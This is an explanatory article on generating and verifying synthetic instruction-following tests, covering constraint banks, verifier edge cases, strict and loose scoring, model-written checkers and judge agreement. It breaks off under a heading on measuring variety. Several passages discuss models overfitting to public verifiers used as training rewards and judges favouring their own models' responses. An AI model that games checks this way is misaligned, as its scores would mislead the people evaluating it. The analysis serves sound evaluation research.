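# Generating synthetic instructions to test how closely language models follow them

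## What an instruction-following test consists of and why models now write them

Much of a large language model's usefulness depends on whether its replies meet the conditions that users set. An instruction-following test measures this with a collection of prompts, each of which combines a task with explicit conditions on how to do it, and a procedure for checking those conditions one at a time. Researchers use such tests to compare models, and developers also use the checks as a training signal. People used to write most of the prompts, but programs and language models now generate a growing share of them.

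### The parts of a test

Suppose the manager of a block of flats wants a notice telling residents that the lift will be out of service on Monday. Writing the notice is the *request*, the task the user wants done, apart from any conditions on the response. The manager adds three conditions, or *constraints*: the notice must be at most 40 words long, use the word "caretaker" exactly once, and sound apologetic. The word limit and the required word are *verifiable constraints*, because a short program can check them by counting. The apologetic tone is a *semantic constraint*, because checking it requires reading the notice and making a judgment. The *verifier* is whatever checks a constraint, such as a few lines of code for the word count and perhaps a second language model (an *LLM judge*) for the tone. If the builders of the test have a language model write some or all of the prompts, that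 model is the *generator*, and it can also be one of the models tested.

Now let the test contain four such notices with the same three constraints, and let one model write all four.

| Notice | At most 40 words | "caretaker" exactly once | Apologetic tone | All three met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift out of service | no (52) | yes | yes | no |
| Water off overnight | no (47) | yes | yes | no |
| Car park closed | yes (38) | yes | yes | yes |
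| Fire alarm test | no (44) | yes | yes | no |
| Share met | 1 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 |

The model satisfied 9 of the 12 constraints, so its *constraint-level pass rate* is 75%. It satisfied every constraint on only one of the four notices, so its *task-level pass rate* is 25%. If all three misses had been on the lift notice, the constraint-level rate would still be 75%, but the task-level rate would also be 75%.

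Let v be 1 when a verifier accepts the response and 0 when it does not. *COMPLEXIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines a pass on a prompt with k constraints as the product v₁ × v₂ × … × vₖ, so one failed constraint fails the prompt. The task-level rate is the average of that product over all prompts, and the constraint-level rate is the average of all the individual v values. The task-level rate cannot exceed the constraint-level rate when every prompt has the same number of constraints, but it can when the numbers differ and a model does badly on the prompts with the most constraints. *IFHierBench* (2026), a test in which constraints are nested inside other constraints, reports a task-level rate of 33.2% and a constraint-level rate of 24.1% for Gemini-3-Flash.

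The task-level rate is closer to what the manager cares about, which is whether the notice can go up on the wall. It falls quickly as constraints accumulate. On the program-checked half of ComplexIF, 14 models pass on average 33.4% of tasks with one constraint, 20.5% of those with two and 12.5% of those with three, while the constraint-level rate stays between 33.4% and 40.1%. The task-level rate therefore falls because each added constraint is another chance to fail, not because individual constraints get harder when combined. It would fall faster if successes were independent. Three independent constraints, each with a 40% chance of success, would all be met about 6% of the time, half the rate Xu and colleagues observed. Successes cluster presumably in part because the average mixes strong models with weak ones and easy prompts with hard ones.

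A fine-grained test shows which kinds of constraint a model fails. The bottom row of the table shows that the model has no trouble with tone or vocabulary but cannot keep to a length. A reader who gave each notice a single mark out of ten might well have given all four a seven, which would hide this. Results on ComplexIF, a real test, vary in the same way. In the half checked by programs, models satisfy 37.5% of the format constraints. In the other half, a *rubric*, or list of yes/no criteria, covers mostly semantic constraints such as keeping a persona, and the models satisfy 90.6% of the individual criteria. Gemini 3.1 Pro leads on format and Claude Opus 4.6 on the rubrics. A single overall rating would hide these differences.

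### IFEval and who wrote it

IFEval, which researchers at Google and Yale published in November 2023, made this way of scoring standard. Evaluation at the time relied on human ratings, which are slow, expensive and hard to reproduce, or on judgments by language models, which are only as reliable as the model making them. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, avoided both by including only conditions that a program could check, such as "Write 450 to 500 words", and leaving out those it could not, such as "Write with a funny tone".

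They arrived at 25 types of verifiable constraint in nine groups. Some concern length (words, sentences, paragraphs) or keywords that the response must include, avoid or repeat a set number of times. Others fix the language, the letter case, the opening or closing phrase, or a format such as bullet points or JSON, a notation for structured data. One forbids commas. Most types have a blank to fill, so that one prompt may set a limit of 400 words and another of 487. The finished test has 541 prompts, and these carry 834 constraints, according to the count in *On the Information Loss of Multi-Token Prediction* (2026), or about one and a half per prompt. (Zhou and colleagues say "instruction" for constraint, and call the two pass rates instruction-level and prompt-level accuracy.)

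How much of this did people write? The obvious method is to glue constraints onto a plain prompt such as "write an essay". Zhou and colleagues saw two problems with it. Randomly chosen constraints can contradict each other, as when one demands five paragraphs and another fewer than 20 words. And if every word limit comes in the same sentence, a good score may mean only that the model copes well with that sentence. They therefore worked in four steps:

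1. They took base prompts and appended one to three randomly selected constraints to each.
2. They used few-shot prompting, which means showing a language model a few worked examples and having it continue in the same way, to find illogical prompts, and removed those.
3. They used few-shot prompting again to rephrase each remaining prompt.
4. They checked and edited the rephrased prompts by hand, one by one.

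A language model thus did the second and third steps, and people did the fourth. The appending in the first step is mechanical, and the IFEval paper does not specify where the base prompts came from. *LIFT* (2026), which introduces a newer test, lists IFEval's authoring as "manual" in a comparison of benchmarks, but that is accurate only for the last step. IFEval is better described as an early synthetic test with complete human review. Much of its wording already came from a model, so the larger change in newer pipelines is in how much of the output a person reads.

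### A test close to its ceiling

IFEval was hard when it appeared. GPT-4 met every constraint on 76.89% of the prompts and met 83.57% of the individual constraints. Google's smaller PaLM 2 S met 43.07% and 55.76%. These are strict scores, meaning the verifier checks the response exactly as the model wrote it. A looser variant allows stray formatting.

Two years later there was little left to measure. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, put GPT-5 at 95.9% on the strict task-level rate, which leaves 22 failed prompts out of 541. Qwen3-4B, a model of only about four billion parameters, reached 85.2% and so passed GPT-4's original score comfortably. (Dong and colleagues had first corrected some flawed prompts, so the comparison with 2023 is not exact.)

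Scores from late 2026 are slightly higher again. The best result on LLM Reference's *IFEval*, a leaderboard page that collects published scores, is 96.8. LFM3-1.7B, a Liquid AI model with 1.7 billion parameters, is next at 96.7. Sarvam-105B-1711 scores 96.5 on the strict task-level rate, which beats GPT-5 by about three prompts.

These numbers do not all measure the same thing. Ollama, a service for distributing and running open models, lists an earlier Liquid AI model's score as an average of the strict and loose versions of both pass rates. The same averaging would have raised GPT-4's 2023 score from 76.9 to 81.3. If Liquid AI also averaged the small model's score this way, its strict task-level rate is probably somewhat lower than the reported number. Even so, models of very different sizes now score within a few points of each other, so the test is no longer very useful for ranking them.

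Besides having little headroom, IFEval is vulnerable to overfitting. Its prompts and verifiers have been public since 2023, and a verifier that can grade a response can also be used to reward one. Developers use such checks in *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), which rewards a model when an automatic check accepts its response. A model may therefore become good at IFEval's 25 constraint types without becoming equally good at others. IFBench, a 2025 successor, introduced 58 new types to test this. On the Ollama page, Liquid AI's LFM2.5-1.2B scores 86.23 on IFEval and 47.33 on IFBench, and Qwen3-1.7B falls from 73.68 to 21.33. The two columns follow different scoring conventions, but these hardly differ enough to explain gaps of 39 and 52 points. The models may have overfitted to IFEval, or the new constraints may just be harder, and these scores are not enough to distinguish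 the two explanations.

The argument for generating tests automatically is that a fixed set of prompts eventually stops being useful, and commissioning a new one from human writers every year or two is slow and expensive. The pipeline behind ComplexIF has settings for the number of constraints and the number of conversational turns, so harder versions need no new annotation, as Xu and colleagues point out. On the current version, Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest of the 14 models, passes only 48.4% of the program-checked tasks, and the average is 25.1%. ComplexIF seems to measure an ability related to the one IFBench measures, since seven open-weight models rank in nearly the same order on both (a rank correlation of 0.82), though they score about half as high on ComplexIF. IFHierBench makes its prompts harder by nesting the constraints. GPT-5.5 passes 86.7% of the prompts when the constraints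 form a flat list, 49.3% with one level of nesting and 35.3% at the deepest level.

### Three degrees of synthesis

Synthetic instructions differ in how much of the writing is delegated to a model. At the low end, a program fills in templates. COLLIE, one of the earlier benchmarks of this kind, starts from a formal specification of a constraint and uses a grammar to convert it into an English instruction; its 2,080 test cases come from 13 constraint structures. Dong and colleagues did something similar on a small scale with 48 IFEval prompts that contain a word limit. They had GPT-5-mini turn each prompt into a template with two blanks, one for the relation ("at least", "at most" or "around") and one for the number. A program then filled in every multiple of ten from 50 to 800. Three relations, 76 numbers and 48 templates make 10,944 prompts. Each comes with a verifier, because the program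 can pass the number it writes into the prompt to the check as well. The variations also showed, as 48 fixed prompts could not have, that a change as slight as "at most 600" to "at most 610" could make the model they tested, Qwen3-8B, fail in many cases.

At the next level, a language model rewrites an existing request, topic or document, called the *seed*. IFEval's rephrasing step is one example, and the larger set of variants that Dong and colleagues later built from its prompts is another. In the program-checked half of ComplexIF, a model removes the output conditions from each seed request until only a topic remains. The pipeline then draws constraints from a bank in which each has a verifier, and a model works them into the wording of a conversation. Xu and colleagues call the results realistic partly because every topic comes from an existing user request. However, one of their three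 seed sources is the opening turns of Multi-IF, a benchmark that extends IFEval, so some of these "user requests" derive from prompts that a language model had already rephrased in 2023.

In the most automated tests, a model writes the request, the constraints and the criteria for judging the response. The rubric half of ComplexIF comes close to this. For each of its 1,471 tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the user's side of the conversation and a new list of yes/no criteria. There are 10,003 criteria in all, of which an LLM judge checks 7,959. People still shape the tasks indirectly, because the tasks are derived from 517 prompts in an earlier benchmark with human-written criteria, and each new criterion has to be of the same type as the human one it replaces.

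Each degree raises a different doubt about *construct validity*, which is how well a score reflects the ability that the test is meant to measure. With templates, a model that passes may only be recognising the sentence frame rather than following the condition, a worry that led Zhou and colleagues to rephrase their prompts. With rewritten seeds, the new prompt may no longer set the condition that the verifier checks. If a model changes "450 words" to "about a page", for example, the check no longer fits the prompt. When a model writes everything, the test may reflect that model's idea of a good response, and a model may score well by sharing that idea. Claude Opus 4.6 leads the rubric half of ComplexIF, which it also wrote. Its lead may simply reflect ability. Xu and colleagues average the verdicts of three judges, Opus itself and two OpenAI models, which reduces the effect of any bias Opus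 has towards its own responses, but all three judges apply the criteria that Opus wrote.

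## Writing constraints and the checks that decide them

A synthetic test draws its constraints from a *constraint bank*, a list of constraint types with a verifier for each. A faulty verifier spoils every prompt that uses it, so the verifiers are worth getting right before any model generates prompts.

### What an entry in the bank contains

Suppose the manager of the block of flats wants notices in short sentences, because some residents read English slowly. The bank could hold this entry:

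| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Type | longest sentence |
| Parameter | N, a whole number from 8 to 25 |
| Wordings | "Keep every sentence to N words or fewer." / "No sentence should be longer than N words." |
| Verifier | a program that splits the response into sentences and counts the words in each |
| Conflicts | any constraint that demands a sentence of more than N words |

A program picks a constraint type, draws a value for N, inserts it into one of that type's wordings, and passes the same value to the verifier.

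The range matters because a model may handle a constraint at some values and not at others. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, the paper that introduced IFBench, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) trained models on IFEval's constraint types with different ranges of parameter values. In one run, the training and test ranges did not overlap. A limit on the number of sentences, for example, lay between 20 and 40 in training and between 1 and 20 in the test. That model scored consistently lower than one trained on the test's range. Training on a wider range that included the test's values worked about as well as training on the test's range, and often better. A bank whose word counts all fall between 300 and 500 therefore provides little evidence of how well a model follows a limit of 40 words.

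Wording each type of constraint in several ways stops a model from scoring well by recognising one sentence frame, but the wordings have to mean the same thing. "At most 12", "no more than 12" and "fewer than 13" are equivalent, while "fewer than 12" sets the limit one lower. "Around 400 words", which IFEval allows, requires the verifier to apply a tolerance that the prompt doesn't state. If a model does the rewording, it can also change the parameter. Xu and colleagues therefore forbid their rewriting model to change even "8" to "eight", and a program discards any task in which a number or quoted phrase has changed.

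### One verifier and its edge cases

Here is a verifier for the sentence-length entry:

```
function every_sentence_at_most(response, N):
    sentences = split response after each ".", "!" or "?"
                that comes before a space, a line break or the end
    for each sentence in sentences:
        words = split sentence at spaces and line breaks
        if number of words > N:
            return false
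    return true
```

It looks harmless. With N = 12, it disagrees with a reasonable reader about every one of these fragments:

| Text in the notice | Verifier | Reader |
|---|---|---|
| Please ring Mr. Okafor in flat 3 if you need help with shopping. | two sentences, 3 and 10 words: accept | one sentence, 13 words: reject |
| The lift is out of service on Monday – sorry for the trouble. | 13 words, counting the dash: reject | 12 words: accept |
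| The visit is a once-a-year, can't-be-moved, whole-day safety inspection. | 9 words: accept | 14 words, if the parts of a compound count: reject |
| "You can use:" and then two bullet points, "the stairs in the east wing" and "the goods lift by the bins" | one sentence, 17 words with the bullet marks: reject | three short lines: accept |

It also accepts an empty response, which contains no sentence that is too long. (Xu and colleagues count every empty response as a failure, which is the sensible convention.)

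Some of these problems are easy to fix. The program can ignore tokens without a letter or digit, keep a list of abbreviations, and treat a line break as the end of a sentence. But the last fix creates a new error when the model wraps a long sentence over two lines, because the program then counts it as two sentences. The problem in the third row can't be fixed, because readers disagree on whether "once-a-year" is one word or three.

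Published verifiers have the same problem. One IFBench constraint requires each sentence to begin with the last word of the previous one. In a ComplexIF task, Claude Opus 4.6 ended one sentence with "sea" and began the next with "Sea-light", and the checker rejected the poem. Xu and colleagues treat this as the model's error, which is defensible, though someone who reads the compound as two words would have accepted it. They dropped another IFBench constraint type because its checker fails any response that has an asterisk outside a bullet marker, even when the asterisks only put a word in bold.

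One remedy is to put the definition into the prompt. An IFBench constraint that requires the model to copy part of the request specifies that word positions are "split by whitespace". This removes the ambiguity but makes the prompt less natural, since few users define "word" when they write to a chatbot. The other remedy is to label some responses by hand, including many close to the limit, and run the verifier on them before adding it to the bank. Verifiers also change over time. When Xu and colleagues updated theirs to the latest IFBench code, the reference responses for three tasks stopped passing, so published scores should include the verifier version.

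A pass rate of zero is a reason to inspect the checker's code, but it does not prove there is a bug. IFBench includes a request for a 26-sentence story in which the sentences start with the letters A to Z in order. Twelve of the models that Xu and colleagues tested failed it in all 369 attempts. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in 4 of 31, so the checker can accept a response and the constraint is just very hard.

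### Strict and loose scoring

IFEval has a general answer to one group of edge cases. Suppose a prompt says to end an email with "P.S. I do like the cake", and the model complies but puts the words after "P.S." in bold. The markdown asterisks break the exact match, and the strict score records a failure. Zhou and colleagues therefore compute a loose score as well. They define three edits to the response:

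1. remove the asterisks that mark bold and italic text,
2. remove the first line, which is often something like "Sure, here it is:",
3. remove the last line, which is often something like "Hope it helps."

Each of the three edits can be applied or skipped, which gives eight versions of the response, including the original. The loose score for a constraint is 1 if the verifier accepts at least one version. This rule raised GPT-4's task-level pass rate by 2.4 points and PaLM 2 S's by 3.9.

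Loose scoring also passes some responses that break the constraint, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge. For example, a model might write 44 words for a notice limited to 40. If loose scoring removes a six-word first line, the remaining 38 words pass. That is fair when the line is "Here is the notice for residents:", since the manager would not print it. But if the line is "Sorry, the lift is off Monday.", it is part of the notice, and the full notice is over the limit.

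The rule can also pass a prompt with several constraints when no single version of the response meets them all, because it looks for an acceptable version separately for each constraint. Suppose the notice must also open with "Sorry". If the full text does so but exceeds the word limit, and the trimmed text meets the limit but no longer opens with "Sorry", the prompt still passes under the loose score.

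The choice between strict and loose scores can matter a good deal when comparing models. Xu and colleagues ran several open-weight models on IFBench, which reports both. Gemma 4 12B scored 37.0% strict and 43.0% loose, while Qwen3.5 27B scored 44.0% and 44.7%. The gap between them shrank from seven points to less than two, so much of it came from asterisks and framing lines. Strict scoring is right if a program will use the output unchanged. For text that a person will read, it makes sense to report both scores.

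### How IFBench got its constraints

People devised all 58 of IFBench's constraint types. Pyatkin and colleagues asked language-model users outside their team which constraints they had tried, and wrote others themselves to cover skills they considered basic. They then kept only the types they could easily pair with a Python verifier. These types fall into seven groups: count, ratio, words, sentence, format, copy and custom. The team explicitly aimed to make the constraints difficult, for example by requiring a 2:1 ratio of declarative to interrogative sentences.

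IFBench attaches constraints to requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, using only conversations left out of WildChat's public release. Annotators checked that each constraint suited its request, because a constraint about code, for example, does not suit a request for a summary. The test has 300 prompts with one or two constraints each. Eleven of the constraint types, the custom group, are complete requests, such as listing the start dates of Napoleon's battles in a fixed date format, and IFBench does not add these to WildChat requests. Xu and colleagues later placed ten of the eleven in conversations on other topics. They dropped the request for a sorted list of European capitals because its checker accepts only that list, so a response that passes cannot also address the conversation.

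Constraints described as "easily paired with a verifier" vary widely in how easy they are to check. Counting the words in a response is close to trivial. Other types require a minimum number of people's names, or words that alternate between odd and even numbers of syllables. A program that checks either of these has to guess in places, because no list of names is complete and English spelling doesn't determine how many syllables a word has. Verifiability is a matter of degree, and Zhou and colleagues had already conceded that hardly any constraint is free of edge cases.

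Models can overfit to constraint types they have trained on, so Pyatkin and colleagues also wrote a separate set of 29 types for training, called IFTrain. These are simpler building blocks, such as copying a span of the request or starting every sentence with a given word. The training prompts come from a different source, a public fine-tuning dataset. However, the training and test constraints overlap. Both sets include the instruction to place a keyword as the m-th word of the n-th sentence, in almost identical wording. IFTrain also includes smaller versions of two test constraints, with one palindrome instead of ten, and two keywords (used once and twice) instead of four. A model trained on IFTrain has therefore practised a few of the test constraints. These overlaps affect only a small part of the test, but anyone who splits a set of constraints this way should compare the descriptions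 as well as the names.

Pyatkin and colleagues admit that some of their constraints seem contrived. This is partly a result of the method, which requires constraints to be difficult and checkable by a program. Requiring a program check rules out much of what people ask for, and requiring difficulty tends to leave constraints that resemble puzzles.

### Building constraints from a grammar

Writing 58 types of constraint by hand means writing 58 verifiers. *COLLIE* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) instead uses a grammar, which is a small set of parts that combine into many constraints, and checks them all with a single parser.

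The grammar rests on the observation that many constraints either count something or fix what stands at some position, and that they do so at a particular level of text: character, word, sentence, paragraph or passage. If ξ is the model's output, the basic forms are:

- count(ξ, word, "caretaker") = 1, meaning that the word "caretaker" occurs once,
- count(ξ, word, sentence) ≤ 12, meaning that each sentence has at most 12 words,
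- pos(ξ, word, 3) = "lift", meaning that the third word is "lift".

Negative positions count from the end, and the expressions nest. The last word of the second sentence is pos(pos(ξ, sentence, 2), word, −1). "And" (∧) and "or" (∨) join basic constraints into larger ones, so the manager's countable conditions for a one-paragraph notice become

count(ξ, word, paragraph) ≤ 40 ∧ count(ξ, word, "caretaker") = 1 ∧ count(ξ, word, sentence) ≤ 12.

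Fixed rules translate such a formula into English for the prompt, and the parser evaluates the same formula on the response. The formula cannot express the apologetic tone. Yao and colleagues suggest extending the grammar to things like sentiment, but each extension would need its own check.

A formula with its numbers left blank is a *constraint structure*, and the 13 structures in the published dataset are the only part that people wrote. If the blanks were filled at random, some constraints would be impossible to meet, such as a grammatical two-word sentence that begins with "The", and others could be met only by text nobody would write, such as a sentence of 1,928 words. Yao and colleagues therefore took the values from existing text. Their program searches Wikipedia articles, news stories and Project Gutenberg books for a sentence or paragraph that fits the structure, then extracts the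 numbers and words. If it finds a ten-word sentence with "soft" in third place and "beach" in seventh, it can generate an instruction with those requirements, and the original sentence proves that a natural answer exists. This method doesn't work for prohibitions, because any text leaves out countless words, so for those they supplied a short list of "the", "and" and "of".

GPT-4 satisfied 50.9% of these constraints on average. It always succeeded at beginning a sentence with a given word, but succeeded at ending one with a given word only 40% to 60% of the time. A grammar makes such contrasts easy to find because the two constraints differ in a single number. Researchers were still using the dataset as a challenge in 2025, for example in *Self-Steering Language Models*.

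The drawback is that COLLIE's prompts ask only for "a sentence" or "a paragraph", without giving a topic. If a builder attaches the same constraint to a specific request, such as a notice about a lift, the Wikipedia sentence the constraint came from no longer guarantees that a good answer exists.

### Turning a semantic constraint into yes/no criteria

No formula can determine whether a notice sounds apologetic, so evaluators usually break the instruction into separate requirements, each phrased as a yes-or-no question for a reader. For the notice, they might ask "Does it apologise for the inconvenience?" and "Does it avoid blaming residents?" *LIFT* reports that InFoBench, a benchmark from 2024, splits 500 instructions into 2,250 such requirements, an average of 4.5 per instruction.

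Splitting an instruction into separate criteria narrows the judge's task and shows which part a model missed. It also changes what the test measures, because a notice can meet the criteria by apologising and blaming nobody, yet still sound cold. The judge checks the notice against someone's interpretation of what the manager wanted, so it matters who writes the criteria.

People wrote InFoBench's criteria, and some newer benchmarks rely on experts, which is slow and costly. ComplexIF and LIFT-Bench, the test that *LIFT* introduces, use models instead. LIFT-Bench asks for a document with a given outline and attaches constraints to individual sections. A mid-sized open model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, proposes what each section should cover. For ComplexIF, Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled each original human-written constraint as checkable by a program or needing a judge, and then Claude Opus 4.6 wrote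 replacements of the same type.

Model-written criteria also need checking. Xu and colleagues deleted 462 criteria that concerned an earlier turn of the conversation or all turns at once, because the test scores only the final response. They removed 17 tasks that had only such criteria.

A good criterion can catch failures that a program can't detect. In one ComplexIF task, the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) describes a social media adviser whose knowledge ends in early 2023 and who should admit this when asked about later trends. The user asks for the latest hashtags in June 2024. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept the playful tone, included an emoji and confidently described the platform's current state. It passed five of the six criteria and failed the one about admitting its limits.

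### Checks written by a model

Models can write verifier code as well as criteria. *Self-play with Execution Feedback* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2024) described AutoIF, the best-known early method for doing this. (This is a different Dong from the one who varied IFEval's prompts.) AutoIF produces training data, but test builders face the same problem of how to trust code that nobody has read.

The process starts with a short list of hand-written constraints, which a model rewrites into many more. For each one, the model writes several verification functions and several test cases, each a sample response with the verdict it should get. The functions and cases then vet each other:

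1. A function must run without errors.
2. It must give the right verdict on more than half of the test cases.
3. A test case must get the right verdict from more than half of the functions.
4. The constraint stays only if at least one function and one test case survive.

A further step guards against code that works but checks the wrong thing. The model reads a function and writes the instruction it seems to enforce. A second model compares this with the original instruction, and the constraint is discarded if the two contradict each other.

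A threshold of one half is lenient. Suppose the constraint "use the word 'caretaker' exactly once" has three checking functions and four test cases, in which the word appears once, not at all, twice, and once with a capital letter. Two functions count correctly. The third checks only whether the word is present, so it wrongly accepts the response with two uses. It still gets three of the four cases right, and the other two functions judge the remaining case correctly, so all the functions and cases pass the threshold. AutoIF can tolerate this because a response enters the training data only if more than half of the functions accept it, and the faulty function is outnumbered. A test that keeps only one function per constraint lacks this safeguard and should require the right verdict on every case.

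Dong and colleagues measured the value of each step by removing it and training a small model, Qwen2-7B, on the resulting data. The model's loose constraint-level score on IFEval fell by 3.0 points without the mutual vetting, 1.7 without the translation back into words, and 3.8 without any quality control. These drops show that the filters improve training, but they don't measure how many faulty verifiers remain.

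Voting also cannot remove an error that the functions and the test cases share, which is likely when one model writes both. The evidence comes mainly from neighbouring fields. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, notes that unit tests written by a model tend to match the faulty code written alongside them. *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025) reports that models make similar mistakes in code while human mistakes vary, and that checks built from model-generated data often miss bugs written by people. *CP-SynC* (2026) measured how often model-written checkers reject correct solutions to puzzles and scheduling-type problems. Checkers written by Claude Sonnet 4 rejected 14.7% of the reference solutions, and those written by a Gemini model rejected 26%. Such problems are harder to check than a word count, so the rates for simple constraints are probably lower,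 but the measured rates are high enough to justify testing generated code against human verdicts. *AutoPyVerifier* (2026) automates part of the work of repairing such code by showing a model the responses that its Python checks wrongly accepted or rejected and asking for a better version.

### Combining code with a judge

AutoIF discards whatever code cannot check. Su, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs*, wanted a verifier for any instruction, so their system, NSVIF, uses both code and an LLM judge. Given an instruction and a response, a model lists the constraints and writes a logical formula that relates them, for example "A and B, and if C then D". It labels each constraint as logical or semantic, then writes and runs a Python program for each logical constraint and writes a short question for an LLM judge for each semantic one. A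 solver, a program that evaluates logical formulas, then combines the verdicts.

To test NSVIF, Su and colleagues built VIFBench, which contains 820 pairs of an instruction and a response. The response satisfies every constraint in 391 pairs and breaks at least one in the other 429. They compared NSVIF with a plain judge, in which the same model reads the whole instruction and response and gives one verdict. Their main measure is F1, calculated as 2PR / (P + R), where precision P is the share of accepted responses that were fully compliant and recall R is the share of fully compliant responses that the verifier accepted.

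| Verifier, all using GPT-4.1 | F1 | Bad responses accepted | Good responses rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain judge | 69.1% | 347 | 2 |
| NSVIF without generated code | 84.0% | 81 | 49 |
| NSVIF | 94.8% | 23 | 18 |

The plain judge is worse than its F1 suggests. A verifier that accepted all 820 responses would have a precision of 47.7% and a recall of 100%, for an F1 of 64.6%. GPT-4.1 did only slightly better, largely because it estimated word counts instead of counting. Asking about one constraint at a time and leaving the logic to the solver added about 15 points, and using code to count added another 11.

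The result reversed with GPT-4o-mini, a small model, where NSVIF reached 37.3% and the plain judge 66.6%. The model identified the constraints well enough but miscategorized at least one in 508 of the 820 instructions. For instance, it classified being about education as something code could check, and wrote a program that searched the text for the word "education".

VIFBench is easier for verifiers than real use would be. It has only two types of semantic constraint, tone and topic, which Su and colleagues chose because people disagree about them least. But a test builder has an easier job than NSVIF does. The constraints are already known, so nothing needs extracting, and a person can review the choice between code and judge once, when the constraint type is added to the bank. Some of NSVIF's errors are also avoidable. All 23 bad responses that it accepted got through because the model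 altered the text while passing it to the checker, and an ordinary program would pass the saved response unchanged.

### How far to trust a judge

For the constraints that do need a judge, the score can depend on which judge gives it. Xu and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-OSS 120B grade the same responses to ComplexIF's rubric tasks. Changing the judge moved a model's task-level pass rate by 7.1 points on average and by up to 8.7. Opus was the most lenient judge for 12 of the 14 models, and GPT-5.5 was the strictest for 13. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and its successor 4.6 differ by only 1.8 points on this test, so a score is hard to interpret without the judge's name. The ranking of the models barely changed, with rank correlations of at least 0.97 between any two judges.

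On individual criteria, two judges gave the same verdict 94% to 96% of the time. This sounds reassuring, but about 90% of the criteria pass under any judge, and two judges who approve nearly everything will agree nearly always, whether or not they read the responses. (The figure also includes criteria that a program decided, on which the judges could not differ. Without those it is 93% to 94.5%.)

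Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ the agreement expected by chance, then

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Here is an invented example with roughly ComplexIF's proportions. Two judges grade 1,000 criteria, and each passes 920:

| | Judge B passes | Judge B fails |
|---|---|---|
| Judge A passes | 892 | 28 |
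| Judge A fails | 28 | 52 |

The two judges agree on 944 of the 1,000 criteria, or 94.4%. If each judge assigned its 920 passes at random, both would pass a criterion with probability 0.92 × 0.92 and both would fail it with probability 0.08 × 0.08, so they would agree 85.3% of the time. This gives κ = (0.944 − 0.853) / (1 − 0.853) ≈ 0.62. In the table, judge B passes 28 of the 80 criteria that judge A fails, more than a third. The judges mostly agree about which criteria are met, but they often disagree about failures, which a test is meant to find.

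The three real judges had kappas between 0.53 and 0.64, usually described as moderate agreement. Xu and colleagues suggest that the disagreements average out over thousands of criteria. That would explain the stable ranking, but a verdict on a single response remains unreliable.

Agreement between judges also cannot reveal an error that they all make, so someone has to compare a judge with people, as *LIFT* does. Annotators labelled 305 responses, each against one criterion, and found that 227 met it and 78 did not. The benchmark's judge, Gemma-4-31B, accepted 221 of the 227 but also 45 of the 78. *LIFT* reports a macro-F1 of 0.73, the average of the F1 scores for recognising responses that met their criterion (0.90) and those that did not (0.56). Raw agreement is 83%, and kappa works out at about 0.47. A separate problem is that judges may favour their own model's responses.

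A judge this lenient raises scores and narrows the gaps between them. Suppose it accepts 97% of good responses and 58% of bad ones, as in this sample. A model that meets a share q of its criteria will then score 0.97q + 0.58(1 − q). A reported 90% corresponds to a true rate of about 82%, and a reported 85% to about 69%, so a five-point gap on the leaderboard reflects a true gap of about thirteen points. The sample deliberately included many responses that an earlier judge had rejected, so the exact figures will not carry over to ordinary use, but the direction of the effect should. This effect is also consistent with the ComplexIF result, in which the choice of judge affected the models' scores but not their ranking.

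The most useful finding in *LIFT* is that every judge shown only the passage a criterion applied to beat every judge shown the full document, even though the models differed in strength. When Gemma-4-31B received the whole prompt and document, it accepted 292 of the 305 responses and its macro-F1 was 0.54. With only the relevant passage, its macro-F1 was 0.73. Adding the grading scale to the judge's prompt changed the result by at most a point.

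### Choosing between program, judge and both

The choice is best made separately for each constraint type, with a few dozen responses that people have labelled, including plenty of near misses.

1. Use a program if the prompt can state whatever the code assumes, such as what separates two words, and the code matches the labels on everything except a few borderline responses. A required word, a length limit and valid JSON normally qualify.
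2. Use a judge if the answer depends on meaning. Give it one criterion and only the relevant passage, and measure how many of the bad responses it catches, since overall agreement will look good regardless. Publish the judge's name with the scores, and compare models only under the same judge.
3. Use both if the constraint has a part to count and a part to read. For "give three reasons for the closure", a program can count the list items and a judge can decide whether each is a reason. The response passes if both accept it.
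4. Leave the constraint out if neither method matches the labels, or if the people who labelled the responses could not agree among themselves.

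## Generating requests that differ from one another

The constraints in a constraint bank have to be attached to requests. Asking a language model for "a new instruction" several hundred times is the easiest way to get these requests, but it tends to produce many near-copies of a few popular ones.

### Why a model repeats itself

Given the same prompt, a language model samples from the same probability distribution every time. Unless the prompt includes the earlier requests, nothing makes the 200th request differ from the first 199. Suppose that ten popular kinds of request, such as a birthday poem or a packing list, each come up 5% of the time, and that 500 rarer kinds each come up 0.1% of the time. A sample of 300 requests will then contain about 15 of each popular kind and miss about 370 of the rarer kinds.

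Raising the *temperature*, a setting that gives unlikely words a better chance, varies the wording but does not reliably produce more useful training examples, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) report in *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning*. In one experiment, Llama-3-8B-Instruct generated text from a Wikipedia dataset at a low and a high temperature. At both settings, most of the output was highly predictable, while human writing covered a wider range. They also argue that a model left to itself generates too many tasks of the kinds it already does well, which would make a test too easy for the model that wrote it.

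Near-copies make a score less precise than it looks. A model that fails one birthday poem will probably fail the next for the same reason, so fifteen poems provide less evidence than fifteen unrelated requests. If n prompts come in groups of m, and results within a group have correlation ρ, they are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent prompts. With 300 prompts in groups of five and ρ = 0.5, that is 100. For a model that passes 80% of them, the 95% margin of error is then about ±7.8 points instead of the ±4.5 that 300 independent prompts would give. The missing kinds of request are a separate problem, which no margin of error reflects. A model could fail all 370 of them without losing a point.

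### Measuring variety

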